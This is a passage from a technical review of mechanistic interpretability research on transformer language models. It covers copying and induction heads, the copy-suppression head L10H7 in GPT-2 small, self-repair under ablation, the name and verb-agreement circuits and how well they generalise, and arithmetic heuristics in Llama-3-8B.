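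Ablating the MLP layer next to the top head did at least as much damage as ablating the head. In Pythia-70m, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head. This doesn't mean that the MLP layer copies anything, since ablating such a large component can do damage for many other reasons. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction heads contribute to copying, and doesn't claim that attention matters more than the MLP layers.

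Distance is a more serious limit. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, trained ordinary transformers with 1.7 billion parameters on web text, in passages of about 4,000 tokens. They then ran the standard test, a random block followed by its repeat, with increasingly long blocks. The models copied worse as the distance between a token and its repeat grew. With blocks of 1,024 tokens, the model with full attention had an average loss of 13.8 on the repeat, worse than the 10.8 that guessing uniformly across the vocabulary would have given. The model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in a million, compared with one in 49,000 for a uniform guess.

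The model was therefore confidently wrong on a sequence half as long as those it was trained on. Ambiguous matches can't explain much of this, because only about 2% of the tokens in a random block that long would occur twice by chance. The model did have induction heads. On short blocks of 64 tokens, ordinary models of this size had 13 to 15 heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3.

So a mechanism can be general over tokens without being general over length. The random-token test usually measures only generality over tokens, since researchers tend to use short blocks. Aoyama and colleagues used at most 50 tokens, and Song and colleagues used 25 in their tests of large models. Song and colleagues also trained a two-layer model that copied longer stretches than those in its training data, which they describe as length generalisation. But all its strings had 64 tokens, and the two copies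 in the longer tests were never further apart than the widest gaps in training, so the tests didn't measure copying from further back than in training. That requires picking out one match among many more candidates, while copying a longer stretch mostly means repeating the same step more times.

Godey and Artzi largely removed the limit. They added a small component that predicts the next token by pointing to a position in the earlier text, and trained new models with it from the start. With full attention, these models copied random blocks almost perfectly at every length tested, and on short blocks they had only 4 induction heads. Godey and Artzi think that ordinary models learn to copy badly because most of the training signal is lost at the unembedding on its way back to the earlier layers.

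Godey and Artzi's copying test doesn't settle whether distance itself is the problem, because the amount of random text grew with the gap. A thousand random tokens are also unlike anything in a normal document. On real text, a model can often use grammar, subject matter and its concept-level heads to narrow down what comes next. About 60% of the tokens in the web text they used had appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token passage, though many of these must be common words like "the" that a model can predict without copying. The ordinary models in the test were also small by current standards and had trained on no more than 200 billion tokens, so larger models may well copy accurately from much further back.

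## Copy suppression: an attention head checked across ordinary text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 small works against copying by lowering the logit of a word the model is about to repeat. They wanted a single description of what the head does on ordinary web text, which is much harder than explaining its behavior on chosen prompts. By their main measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

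### From "love and love" to "love and war"

Without L10H7, GPT-2 small continues "All's fair in love and" with "love". With the head in place, it avoids this mistake in three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love", which has just appeared in the text.
2. At "and", L10H7 computes a query from the residual stream, which now contains the prediction "love". The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
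3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of the token it attends to. "Love" drops, and "war" can overtake it.

L10H7 searches the text for the token that the model currently predicts, whereas an induction head searches for the current token. L10H7 therefore depends on other components to make a prediction first.

To see how common this is, McDougall and colleagues ran the model on OpenWebText, an open copy of the kind of web text GPT-2 was trained on. They sampled from the 5% of positions where the head mattered most, which together accounted for half of its benefit to the model. All three steps were visible in 80% of the sample, meaning that the repeated token was among the model's top ten predictions before L10H7, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits it lowered most. In a passage about Adobe users' easy-to-guess passwords, for example, the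 head lowered the logit for "Adobe" where the next word was "passwords".

### Nearly every token in the vocabulary

The successor-head studies used a table of weights to find what a head writes when it attends to a single token, and the same table can be used to check for copy suppression. A copying head should have large positive entries on the diagonal, where the attended token and the affected token are the same, while a suppressing head should have large negative ones. For 84.7% of GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten lowest in its row. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". These words are common in all kinds of text, so an earlier "the" does little to make the model predict another, and there is less copying to suppress.

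A second table shows where the head attends. With $W_{QK}$ for the matrix that compares queries with keys, it is

$$A = W_U^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)^{\top}$$

The rows stand for tokens the model might be predicting and the columns for tokens that might be in the text. In 95.7% of rows, the largest entry was on the diagonal, so when the model is predicting "love", the head attends to "love" more than to any other token. The pattern was much weaker when the researchers replaced the prediction with the vector of a token in the text. This suggests that the head doesn't just match similar vectors, which might have produced the same pattern because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end.

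These two tables cover far more tokens than the eight families used to test successor heads. But they leave out context, so McDougall and colleagues checked the first table against real text. Where L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases, not far below the 84.7% predicted from the weights.

### Deleting everything except copy suppression

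The 76.9% figure comes from an ablation that removes whatever the description leaves out. If the description is complete, this should change nothing. McDougall and colleagues restricted the head in two ways:

- They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with an average.
- From each of those tokens, they kept only the part of the output that lowers that same token's logit.

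They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence. If $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the probability after the ablation, this is

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero if the predictions are identical. The share of the head's effect explained is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{restricted}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

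where the bars are averages over OpenWebText and "removed" means replacing the head's whole direct contribution to the logits with its average. If removing the head moved the predictions by 0.100 and the restricted version moved them by 0.023, the share would be 77%. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, the share was 88.1%.

High scores on this measure are easier to get than they seem. Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50%, though none as high as L10H7, so 76.9% should be compared with a baseline well above zero. KL divergence also gives little weight to changes in unlikely tokens. When McDougall and colleagues used the model's loss instead, copy suppression explained 82% of the head's net effect but only 45% of the absolute changes, which count improvements and harm equally. L10H7 worsens predictions almost as often as it improves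 them, and many of those small changes remain unexplained.

### The missing 23%

Most of the missing effect is lost by restricting what the head writes. Restricting only that preserved 81.1% of the effect, while restricting only where the head's output came from preserved 95.2%. Related words are probably part of the reason. After attending to "prisons", the head may suppress "prison" even more than "prisons", but the ablation keeps only the effect on "prisons". In 42% of the cases McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended one, such as a plural, a capitalised form or another word with the same root.

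It is less clear what triggers the head. The 76.9% figure relies on the head's real attention weights. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed those weights using only the predicted token's direction in the residual stream, the share fell to 25%. It rose to 61% after they included related words and fitted a correction for every token in the vocabulary. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures, the head had attended most to a capitalised word. The researchers suspect that these failures are cases of copy suppression that the simplified version missed, rather than a different behaviour. In a companion post, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, they call this gap the main limitation of the project. They had long assumed that the predicted token's direction was the head's main input because they had run only experiments that agreed with this.

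An average over all text is a much better test of a description than a list of good examples, because anything the description misses lowers its score. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reviews all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by their ten most prominent features, and warns that a head with several roles can look as though it has only one. A test like the one for L10H7 would expose this. For example, the successor head that also completes acronyms should score poorly if it were described only as doing succession.

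### Three labels for one kind of behaviour

On general text, L10H7 lowers the logits of words that GPT-2 small is about to repeat, whether or not they are right. This explains an earlier result from sentences where the model has to choose between two names. The head lowered the logit of the right name there, so Wang and colleagues called it a "negative" head. It seemed odd for training to produce a component that works against the correct answer, but L10H7 lowers the right name because the model is about to repeat it.

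Other narrow tests led to other labels:

| Text | What the model is about to repeat | Lowering it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with two names | The right name | Hurts | Negative name mover |
| A block of random tokens, repeated | The right token | Hurts | Anti-induction head |
| A false statement, then its opening again | The false answer | Helps | Factual recall head |

McDougall and colleagues found that the first two labels often apply to the same heads. L10H7 had the highest score in GPT-2 small on both tests, even though random tokens have nothing to do with names.

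The third label comes from work by Ortu and colleagues, who gave models a false statement, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then prompted them for the same fact. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiment. GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 such prompts. When they multiplied by ten the attention from L10H7 and L11H10 to the false word, the model gave 5,274 true answers. Strengthening random heads by the same amount had little effect.

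The heads were making the model less likely to repeat whatever the prompt had just stated, which can look like factual recall. Campregher and colleagues tested this by replacing the false statements with true ones. If the heads opposed falsehoods, strengthening them should have done no harm, but it cut the share of correct answers to below 70%. Many of the facts the model seemed to recall were also in the prompt. With the heads strengthened, the model gave the true answer 71% of the time when it appeared in the name of the subject, and 23% of the time when it did not.

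### Self-repair, and why ablation can mislead

Copy suppression can also hide the importance of other heads. Suppose a researcher ablates the heads that copy the right name. The prediction that activates L10H7 becomes weaker, so L10H7 lowers that name less, and the model's answer suffers less than expected. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

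$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in what the ablated head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

In the name task, L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair after McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main copying heads. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which normally don't copy a name that other heads are already copying, but start to copy it when those heads are ablated.

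Self-repair occurs in more than one task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it between whole layers when models recalled facts. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for backups. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on general text and found self-repair in several model families. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

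Part of self-repair happens without a backup component. A model rescales its residual stream to a standard size before computing logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. Setting the output of one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M to zero could even raise the logit of a correct answer that the head had supported.

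A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't matter, and researchers can't simply correct for self-repair because it is noisy. It helps to also measure the head's direct contribution. The same caution applies to some results on successor and induction heads, such as the two-point drop in OLMoE, though nobody has shown that self-repair kept that drop small.

Newer models may have a further source of self-repair. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. They saw this on ordinary text, with nothing ablated, in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. The next layer also scaled its correction to the size of the previous layer's output, so removing some of that output should remove some of the correction too. GPT-2 did not show this pattern,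 so L10H7 is not an example of it.

### Similar heads in other models

McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention test on every head of GPT-2 Medium. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three that most opposed the right answer in the name task. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, but no other head showed it as cleanly as L10H7.

In the Pythia models, heads of this kind help with the name task. Tigges and colleagues found that both names are already strong candidates by the time these heads act, and that the heads suppress the name that appears more often, which is the wrong one. A head that works the same way in two models could therefore hurt performance in one and improve it in the other, depending on what the earlier layers predict.

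*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) follows such heads through training. After 2,000 steps, Pythia-160M chose the right name only 32% of the time, worse than guessing, because some heads were already copying the repeated name. The head that later suppresses this copying gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of that name, but 93% by the end of training. Putting the head's final weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap to the final model's performance. The same test closed between 41% and 68% of the gap in two larger Pythia models. In two GPT-2 models trained separately, suppression again developed late, but in different heads.

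This order fits McDougall and colleagues' guess that such heads form to restrain crude copying by earlier heads. They also guess that the heads curb overconfidence, because removing L10H7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident on balance to underconfident.

The order of events can't show which of these guesses is right. Dahiya and Blondin point out that finding out would require changing the training data, or intervening during training, to see whether suppression still develops. They also chose heads by their effect on the name task, so we don't know whether those heads suppress copying across ordinary text as L10H7 does.

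*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes two heads in a small transformer trained to sort lists. Both attend to the same tokens, but one copies them and the other suppresses them. The heads run in parallel and neither receives the other's output, so the suppressing head can't be correcting what the copying head writes. It seems to make small adjustments to the result. Its behavior is also called copy suppression, but it lacks the first of L10H7's three steps.

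Larger models do suppress answers they have already given. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several correct answers, where a model has to avoid repeating itself. In later layers, attention to the earlier answers lowered their logits, but most heads promoted some tokens and suppressed others. If suppression is usually spread across heads that also do other work, that would help explain why nobody has found another head as specialized in suppression as L10H7.

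## Circuits found on one sentence template: indirect objects and verb agreement

L10H7, the head that suppresses copying, is also one of 26 attention heads in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. Wang and colleagues found this circuit in 2022 using prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They also attributed a simple algorithm to the circuit, but later tests showed that the heads are more general than the algorithm.

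### Three steps and seven types of head

The algorithm is:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

The prompts used 15 wordings, 100 first names, and various places and objects. Either name could come first. But the prompts all had the same structure. Each opened by mentioning two people and continued with a clause whose subject was one of them.

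Wang and colleagues traced the circuit with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a head's output only in the input to chosen later components. The replacement values came from the same sentence with three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. They looked first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the early layers.

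| Type of head | Number | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At "and", records that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", uses this record to locate the first |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attends directly to the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", attends to the second "John" and steers later heads away from John |
| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
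| Backup name mover | 8 | Takes over if the name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit |

The "S" stands for the subject, John. The counts include three induction and duplicate-token heads that fit their type only loosely. Induction heads normally promote the token that followed an earlier match, but in this circuit their output points to the first "John".

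The name movers copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues fed the vectors for various names through these heads' OV matrices, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The inhibition heads pass on two things about John: the name itself and the position of its first mention. To separate the two, the researchers patched in the inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which the position or the name was right, reversed or (for the name only) unrelated. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" came out close to

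$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it points to Mary instead, and $t$ is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for Mary's. With a reversed position and the right name, the formula gives −1.32, so the model should prefer "John", and it did (the measured value was −0.99). The position therefore matters more than the name. This may be part of the reason the circuit works for so many names, since a pointer to a position doesn't depend on who is mentioned there.

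When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit except the MLP layers, the logit difference was 87% of the intact model's, but a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came even closer to the intact model. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the model differently. With the worst set they found removed, the two logit differences were 3.09 apart, almost as much as the intact model's whole logit difference. So even on the original sentences, the circuit leaves out some of the ways the model does the task.

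### When both names appear twice

Suppose someone inserts "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the drink. Both names now appear twice, so the algorithm discards both, and a model that followed it would have no basis for choosing between them.

When Wang and colleagues tried sentences like this, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a third mention of John instead of a second mention of Mary did not make the model do worse. Knowing the circuit had therefore helped the researchers find a real weakness, though the model still did much better than guessing.

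In 2024, Nainani and colleagues ran the isolated circuit, as well as the whole model, on such sentences. They also tested a version of the sentence that mentions Mary three times.

| Sentence | Logit difference, whole model | Logit difference, circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| John twice, Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The model's preference for "Mary" weakens as Mary is mentioned more often, while the circuit's preference hardly changes. In the last two rows, the circuit scores higher than the full model, although a circuit that followed the three steps would score about zero.

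### Why the isolated circuit outscores the model

The explanation lies in how the researchers isolate the circuit. They keep each head only at certain positions in the sentence. The duplicate-token and induction heads, for example, stay active only at the second "John". Everywhere else, an average over sentences with three unrelated names replaces their output. With a second "Mary" in the sentence, this has the following effect:

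1. In the intact model, the duplicate-token and induction heads record both repetitions, one at the second "Mary" and one at the second "John".
2. Isolating the circuit preserves the record at "John". It overwrites the record at "Mary" with an average from sentences in which no name appears twice.
3. At the final "to", the inhibition heads of the intact model attend to both second mentions, so they steer the name movers away from both names to some extent. In the isolated circuit, only the second "John" still carries a record of repetition.
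4. The name movers therefore avoid John but not Mary, and the logit of "Mary" stays high.

The ablation leaves intact only the path that leads to the right answer. The researchers' choice of positions already determines which of the two repeated names to discard, so the heads don't have to determine it. The circuit's high score is therefore no evidence that the model solves these sentences the same way.

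Such choices vary widely between studies. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six decisions that go into an ablation, including what value replaces the original and whether to ablate at every position or only at some. Any two of the published methods it compares differ in at least one of these decisions. If Nainani and colleagues had kept the duplicate-token heads active at every position, the circuit would have retained the information that Mary was repeated, and its score would probably have been closer to the model's.

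Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. The circuits they found reused every component of the original and added only some input connections. The connection overlap with the original was 92% when both names appeared twice and 85% when Mary appeared three times. This is good evidence that the same heads perform the task on sentences unlike the ones researchers used to find them.

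The three-step algorithm gives no answer on these sentences, so this is not evidence for it. The original prompts couldn't have exposed the problem because each repeated exactly one name, and "discard repeated names" and "discard the subject of the last clause" give the same answer on them. A better description would have to weight repetitions, with each one counting against a name and John's counting more than Mary's. Nobody has established why John's would count more.

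Describing a single circuit may be a simplification even for the standard sentences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the circuit for one prompt at a time. These circuits fall into groups by which name comes first in GPT-2 small, but depend more on the wording in Pythia-160M.

### New objects, new names and a new frame

A more ordinary test changes the words but keeps the pattern of repetition. In *From Correlation to Cause* (May 2026), Munigety ran this test on GPT-2 small, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the names. Munigety patched one head's output at the final position from one prompt into the other, and measured how much this closed the gap between the prompts' logit differences.

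L9H9, the strongest name mover, closed the whole gap on the original prompts, scoring 1.02. It scored 1.07 with new places and objects, and 0.96 in a new frame where "it was John who handed" replaces "John gave". The scores of the other two name movers and L10H7 also stayed about the same. With eight new names, such as Anna and Peter, the model chose the right name every time, though Munigety gives no scores for single heads on these prompts.

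These results show that the name movers also work with new content words and in one new sentence frame. They provide little evidence about the algorithm, because every prompt still has one name that appears twice and another that appears once. They also mostly concern the algorithm's last step. The paired prompts had the same structure and the patches were at the final position, so the experiment didn't test how the model detects the repetition.

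The heads carried over better than the features of a sparse autoencoder that Munigety trained on the same model. Some of these features fired strongly when a particular name was the right answer. They kept firing in the new frame but had less effect on the answer. Ablating one lowered the logit difference by 0.42 on average, down from 0.89. None of the ten most selective features was the main one for any of the new names.

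### Choosing a colour with the same heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested the circuit on a task with a different subject and structure. A prompt lists, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour. A worked example comes first, to get the model to answer with a colour.

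They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small did badly on this task. They first traced the name circuit in the larger model and found all the types of head that Wang and colleagues had described. Unlike in GPT-2 small, the main negative name mover attends to the repeated name instead of the correct one, so it helps the model choose the correct name.

On the colour task, GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that duplicate-token and induction heads link "pencil" in the question to "pencil" in the list. Three other heads, which they call content gatherers, carry this information to the end of the prompt. Mover heads then copy a colour into the output, and most of them are the same heads that copy names. When the researchers blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy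 fell to 35%, about what random choice among the three colours would give. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers had no effect.

Among the most important 2% of heads for each task, the name and colour circuits shared 25 of 32, or 78%. This is much more than two arbitrary tasks would share. In the same model, the circuit for choosing a later year shared only 17% of its components with the name circuit and 22% with the colour circuit.

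However, such an overlap could come mostly from steps that many tasks need. Any task whose answer is a word from the prompt requires some way of copying that word. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no", where heads may carry over only because they help produce that kind of answer. It also warns against presuming either reuse or failure in a new setting.

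Stronger evidence from Merullo and colleagues came from a part of the circuit that didn't work on the colour prompts. In the name task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong name. The inhibition heads were also active on the colour prompts, but they attended to all three colours, including the right one, so they didn't help. If the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads is general, making the inhibition heads attend only to the wrong colours should improve the answers.

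The researchers forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The change requires knowing in advance which colours are wrong, so it isn't a practical repair. Part of the gain is unsurprising because the negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Redirecting that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%.

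Redirecting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, a more interesting result because these heads work mainly through other heads. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. So a connection between heads that researchers had found on names worked the same way on colours once it had a suitable input. This is much better evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism than a count of shared heads.

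Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model fails to use its inhibition heads properly on its own because the information they need arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the model may not have finished determining which object the question is about when the inhibition heads run. In a deeper model, similar heads might come late enough to use this information.

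### Subject and verb in Pythia-1B

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues tested a circuit for verb agreement on many more kinds of sentence. The circuit makes Pythia-1B continue "The guard near the doctors" with "is" and "The guards near the doctors" with "are". They found it on this one template and reduced it, partly by hand, to 18 MLP neurons and one attention head.

Ten of the neurons act at the subject, firing strongly on plural nouns and hardly at all on singular nouns or other kinds of word. The head, L13H7, carries the information to the last word before the verb. A single direction in its output accounts for essentially all of its effect. At that last word, three neurons promote the right form of the verb and five suppress it. Ablating the five increased the model's preference for the right form by about a quarter.

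To test the circuit, Yao and colleagues ran the model on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced the circuit's activations with those from the plural version, and checked whether the verb changed (they also did the reverse). Let $G$ be the log probability of the verb that fits the original sentence minus that of the other verb. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{patched}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{other}}}$$

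where $G_{\text{other}}$ comes from running the model on the other version of the sentence. A value of 100% means that patching the circuit has the same effect as changing the subject itself.

| Test | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Original template | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 80% |
| "The guard" | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 82% |
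| 13 new subjects | 82% |
| 36 new verb pairs, such as "runs" and "run" | 85% |
| Added adjectives or opening phrases | 81% to 88% |
| Adverb before the verb | 42% |

For comparison, replacing all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, gave 88% on the original template. The Wikipedia result matters most for the claim that the circuit is general, because nobody wrote those sentences to fit the template. But Yao and colleagues chose sentences with a similar form. Most have a subject, then a phrase such as "of the nave", then the verb, so they are less varied than Wikipedia text in general.

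The circuit's activations also often worked when moved from one sentence type to another. For example, activations from sentences like "The guard that liked the doctor" gave a sufficiency of 97% on the original template. Activations from the bare "The guard" gave only 53% to 59% on the longer sentences.

### What an adverb changes

Pythia-1B still handles verb agreement when an adverb comes before the verb, even though the circuit fails there. After "The guard near the doctors often", the model prefers the right form of the verb slightly more strongly than it does without "often", with a gap of 3.70 instead of 3.48. Patching the circuit reduced this gap to 0.56, so on average the model still preferred the verb that fitted the original subject. Changing the subject itself would have taken the gap to −3.87.

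Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons before the verb may respond only after a noun phrase. That may be right, but it's probably not the whole explanation. The patch also replaced the output of L13H7, and all later neurons outside the circuit could respond to the new value. If L13H7 still carried all the information about the subject, whichever neurons determine the verb after an adverb would have received the patched signal, and the verb should have changed. So other heads probably carry some of the information to the adverb. One candidate is L15H2, which carries a weaker version of the signal on the original template. Repeating the search for heads on sentences with adverbs would test this.

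The particular head also depends on the training run. Yao and colleagues examined ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410M that started from different random weights. In each run, a few late heads carried the information to the verb, but the leading head differed between runs, ranging from layer 16 to layer 23. In Pythia-1B, L15H7 carried most of this information early in training, and L13H7 did so later. The main successor head of Pythia-160M also changed during training.

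### New words are an easier test than new positions

Both circuits worked well on new words but less well when researchers added words that didn't change the right answer. Each circuit's definition depends on positions in the sentence. The name circuit includes the duplicate-token heads at the second "John" but not at a second "Mary". The agreement circuit includes neurons at the last word before the verb, which is always a noun in the original template. Replacing the names or verbs doesn't change these positions, but adding a second "Mary" or an "often" does.

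The scores were too high for the name circuit and too low for the agreement circuit. The model still answered correctly when the sentences contained adverbs, so checking its answers would not have revealed the problem there. Adding one extra mention of Mary, or one adverb, therefore shows more about whether a circuit works beyond its template than trying a hundred more names in the same template.

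## Two-number arithmetic: an answer assembled from narrow rules

Llama-3-8B completes "226 − 68 =" with "158" in one step, without writing out any working. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that the model produces such answers using many neurons with narrow roles rather than a single procedure. Each neuron responds to a particular pattern in the numbers, such as an answer between 150 and 180, and pushes the model slightly towards answers that fit. They called this a "bag of heuristics". Later work has found more order among these neurons than the name suggests, but nobody has shown that a general-purpose language model answering in one step carries digits the way people do in column addition.

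### Where the model computes the answer

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, had already located the calculation in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They asked it questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and patched in one layer's output from a question with different numbers. Apart from the first MLP layer, which processes the numbers, the layers that affected the answer most were attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20, all at the last position.

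To find out which layers held the answer, the researchers used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A layer that carries only the sum should have no effect in this test, while one that carries the two numbers still should. The later MLP layers at the last position accounted for 40% of the total effect of all MLP layers when the answers differed, but only 4% when they were the same. The attention layers behaved similarly in both cases. So attention brings the numbers to the end of the prompt, and MLP layers there turn them into an answer.

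### Approximate size plus exact remainders

That left open what the MLP layers do with the numbers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) proposed an answer in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right. On "Put together 15 and 93", some components raised the logits of all numbers near 108. Others raised the logits of all even numbers, or of all numbers with the right last digit. The approximate size and the exact remainders after division by 2 and 10 together single out 108.

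The size estimate consists of slow waves over the numbers, and the remainders consist of fast waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Zhou and colleagues filtered out each kind in turn. The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

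The errors also fit the account. Without the slow waves in the MLP layers, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Without the fast waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

This procedure works for any two numbers in the range, but the model had received special training on sums. The evidence that ordinary models use it is less direct. When GPT-J got a sum wrong after seeing four worked examples, its error was a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases. The procedure also depends on the number representations a model learns from ordinary text. A GPT-2 XL trained only on sums had no fast waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

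### Small pushes towards 158

In a study that appeared in October 2024 and was revised in 2025, Nikankin and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without fine-tuning or worked examples. They used prompts with the four basic operations and numbers up to 300, and analysed only those that the model answered correctly.

In Llama-3-8B, activation patching identified a circuit much like the one in GPT-J. One attention head copies the first number to the position of the equals sign, another copies the operator, and a third copies the second number. Six heads and the MLP layers were enough for every operation except multiplication, which needed 20 heads. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96. This measure is fairly lenient because it compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit, so a circuit can score well even if it ranks a wrong number slightly above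 the right one.

They then patched single neurons at the equals sign. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each layer of the second half of the model were enough to keep faithfulness high. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of those numbers. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when the first is even or lies in a certain range. These neurons can't promote the right answer directly, since 226 being even doesn't determine whether 226 − 68 is even. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that later layers use information from them.

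The following invented example shows how rules about the answer could combine. Each rule is of a kind the study found, and it adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits it.

| Rule | 148 | 153 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 in the tens place | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

No rule singles out 158, but it is the only one of these numbers that fits all four.

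To see how many neurons follow such rules, Nikankin and colleagues defined five types. A neuron could respond to a range, a remainder or a pattern of digits, in either of the two numbers or in the answer. It could also respond when the two numbers were equal or, in division only, promote a few unrelated answers. If $k$ prompts fit a rule, the neuron's score for that rule is

$$\frac{\left|\,\{\text{prompts that fit the rule}\} \cap \{\text{the neuron's top } k \text{ prompts}\}\,\right|}{k}$$

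For rules about the answer, the ranking of prompts also accounts for how much the neuron promotes the right answer. With a threshold of 0.6, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

### Removing the rules

If the rules produce the answers, removing the neurons for one rule should mainly lower accuracy on prompts that fit that rule, and for most rules it did. On average, accuracy on those prompts fell by 29 points from 95%, more than on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues say accuracy didn't fall further because some neurons fail to fire on prompts that fit their rule and because other rules support the same answer.

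In a second experiment, they listed the rules that each prompt and its correct answer satisfied, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of neurons that matched other rules. This result is good evidence that the neurons matter on the prompts where their rules apply. But the scores for answer rules already reflect how strongly a neuron promotes the right answer, so removing high-scoring neurons should reduce accuracy no matter how the model calculates.

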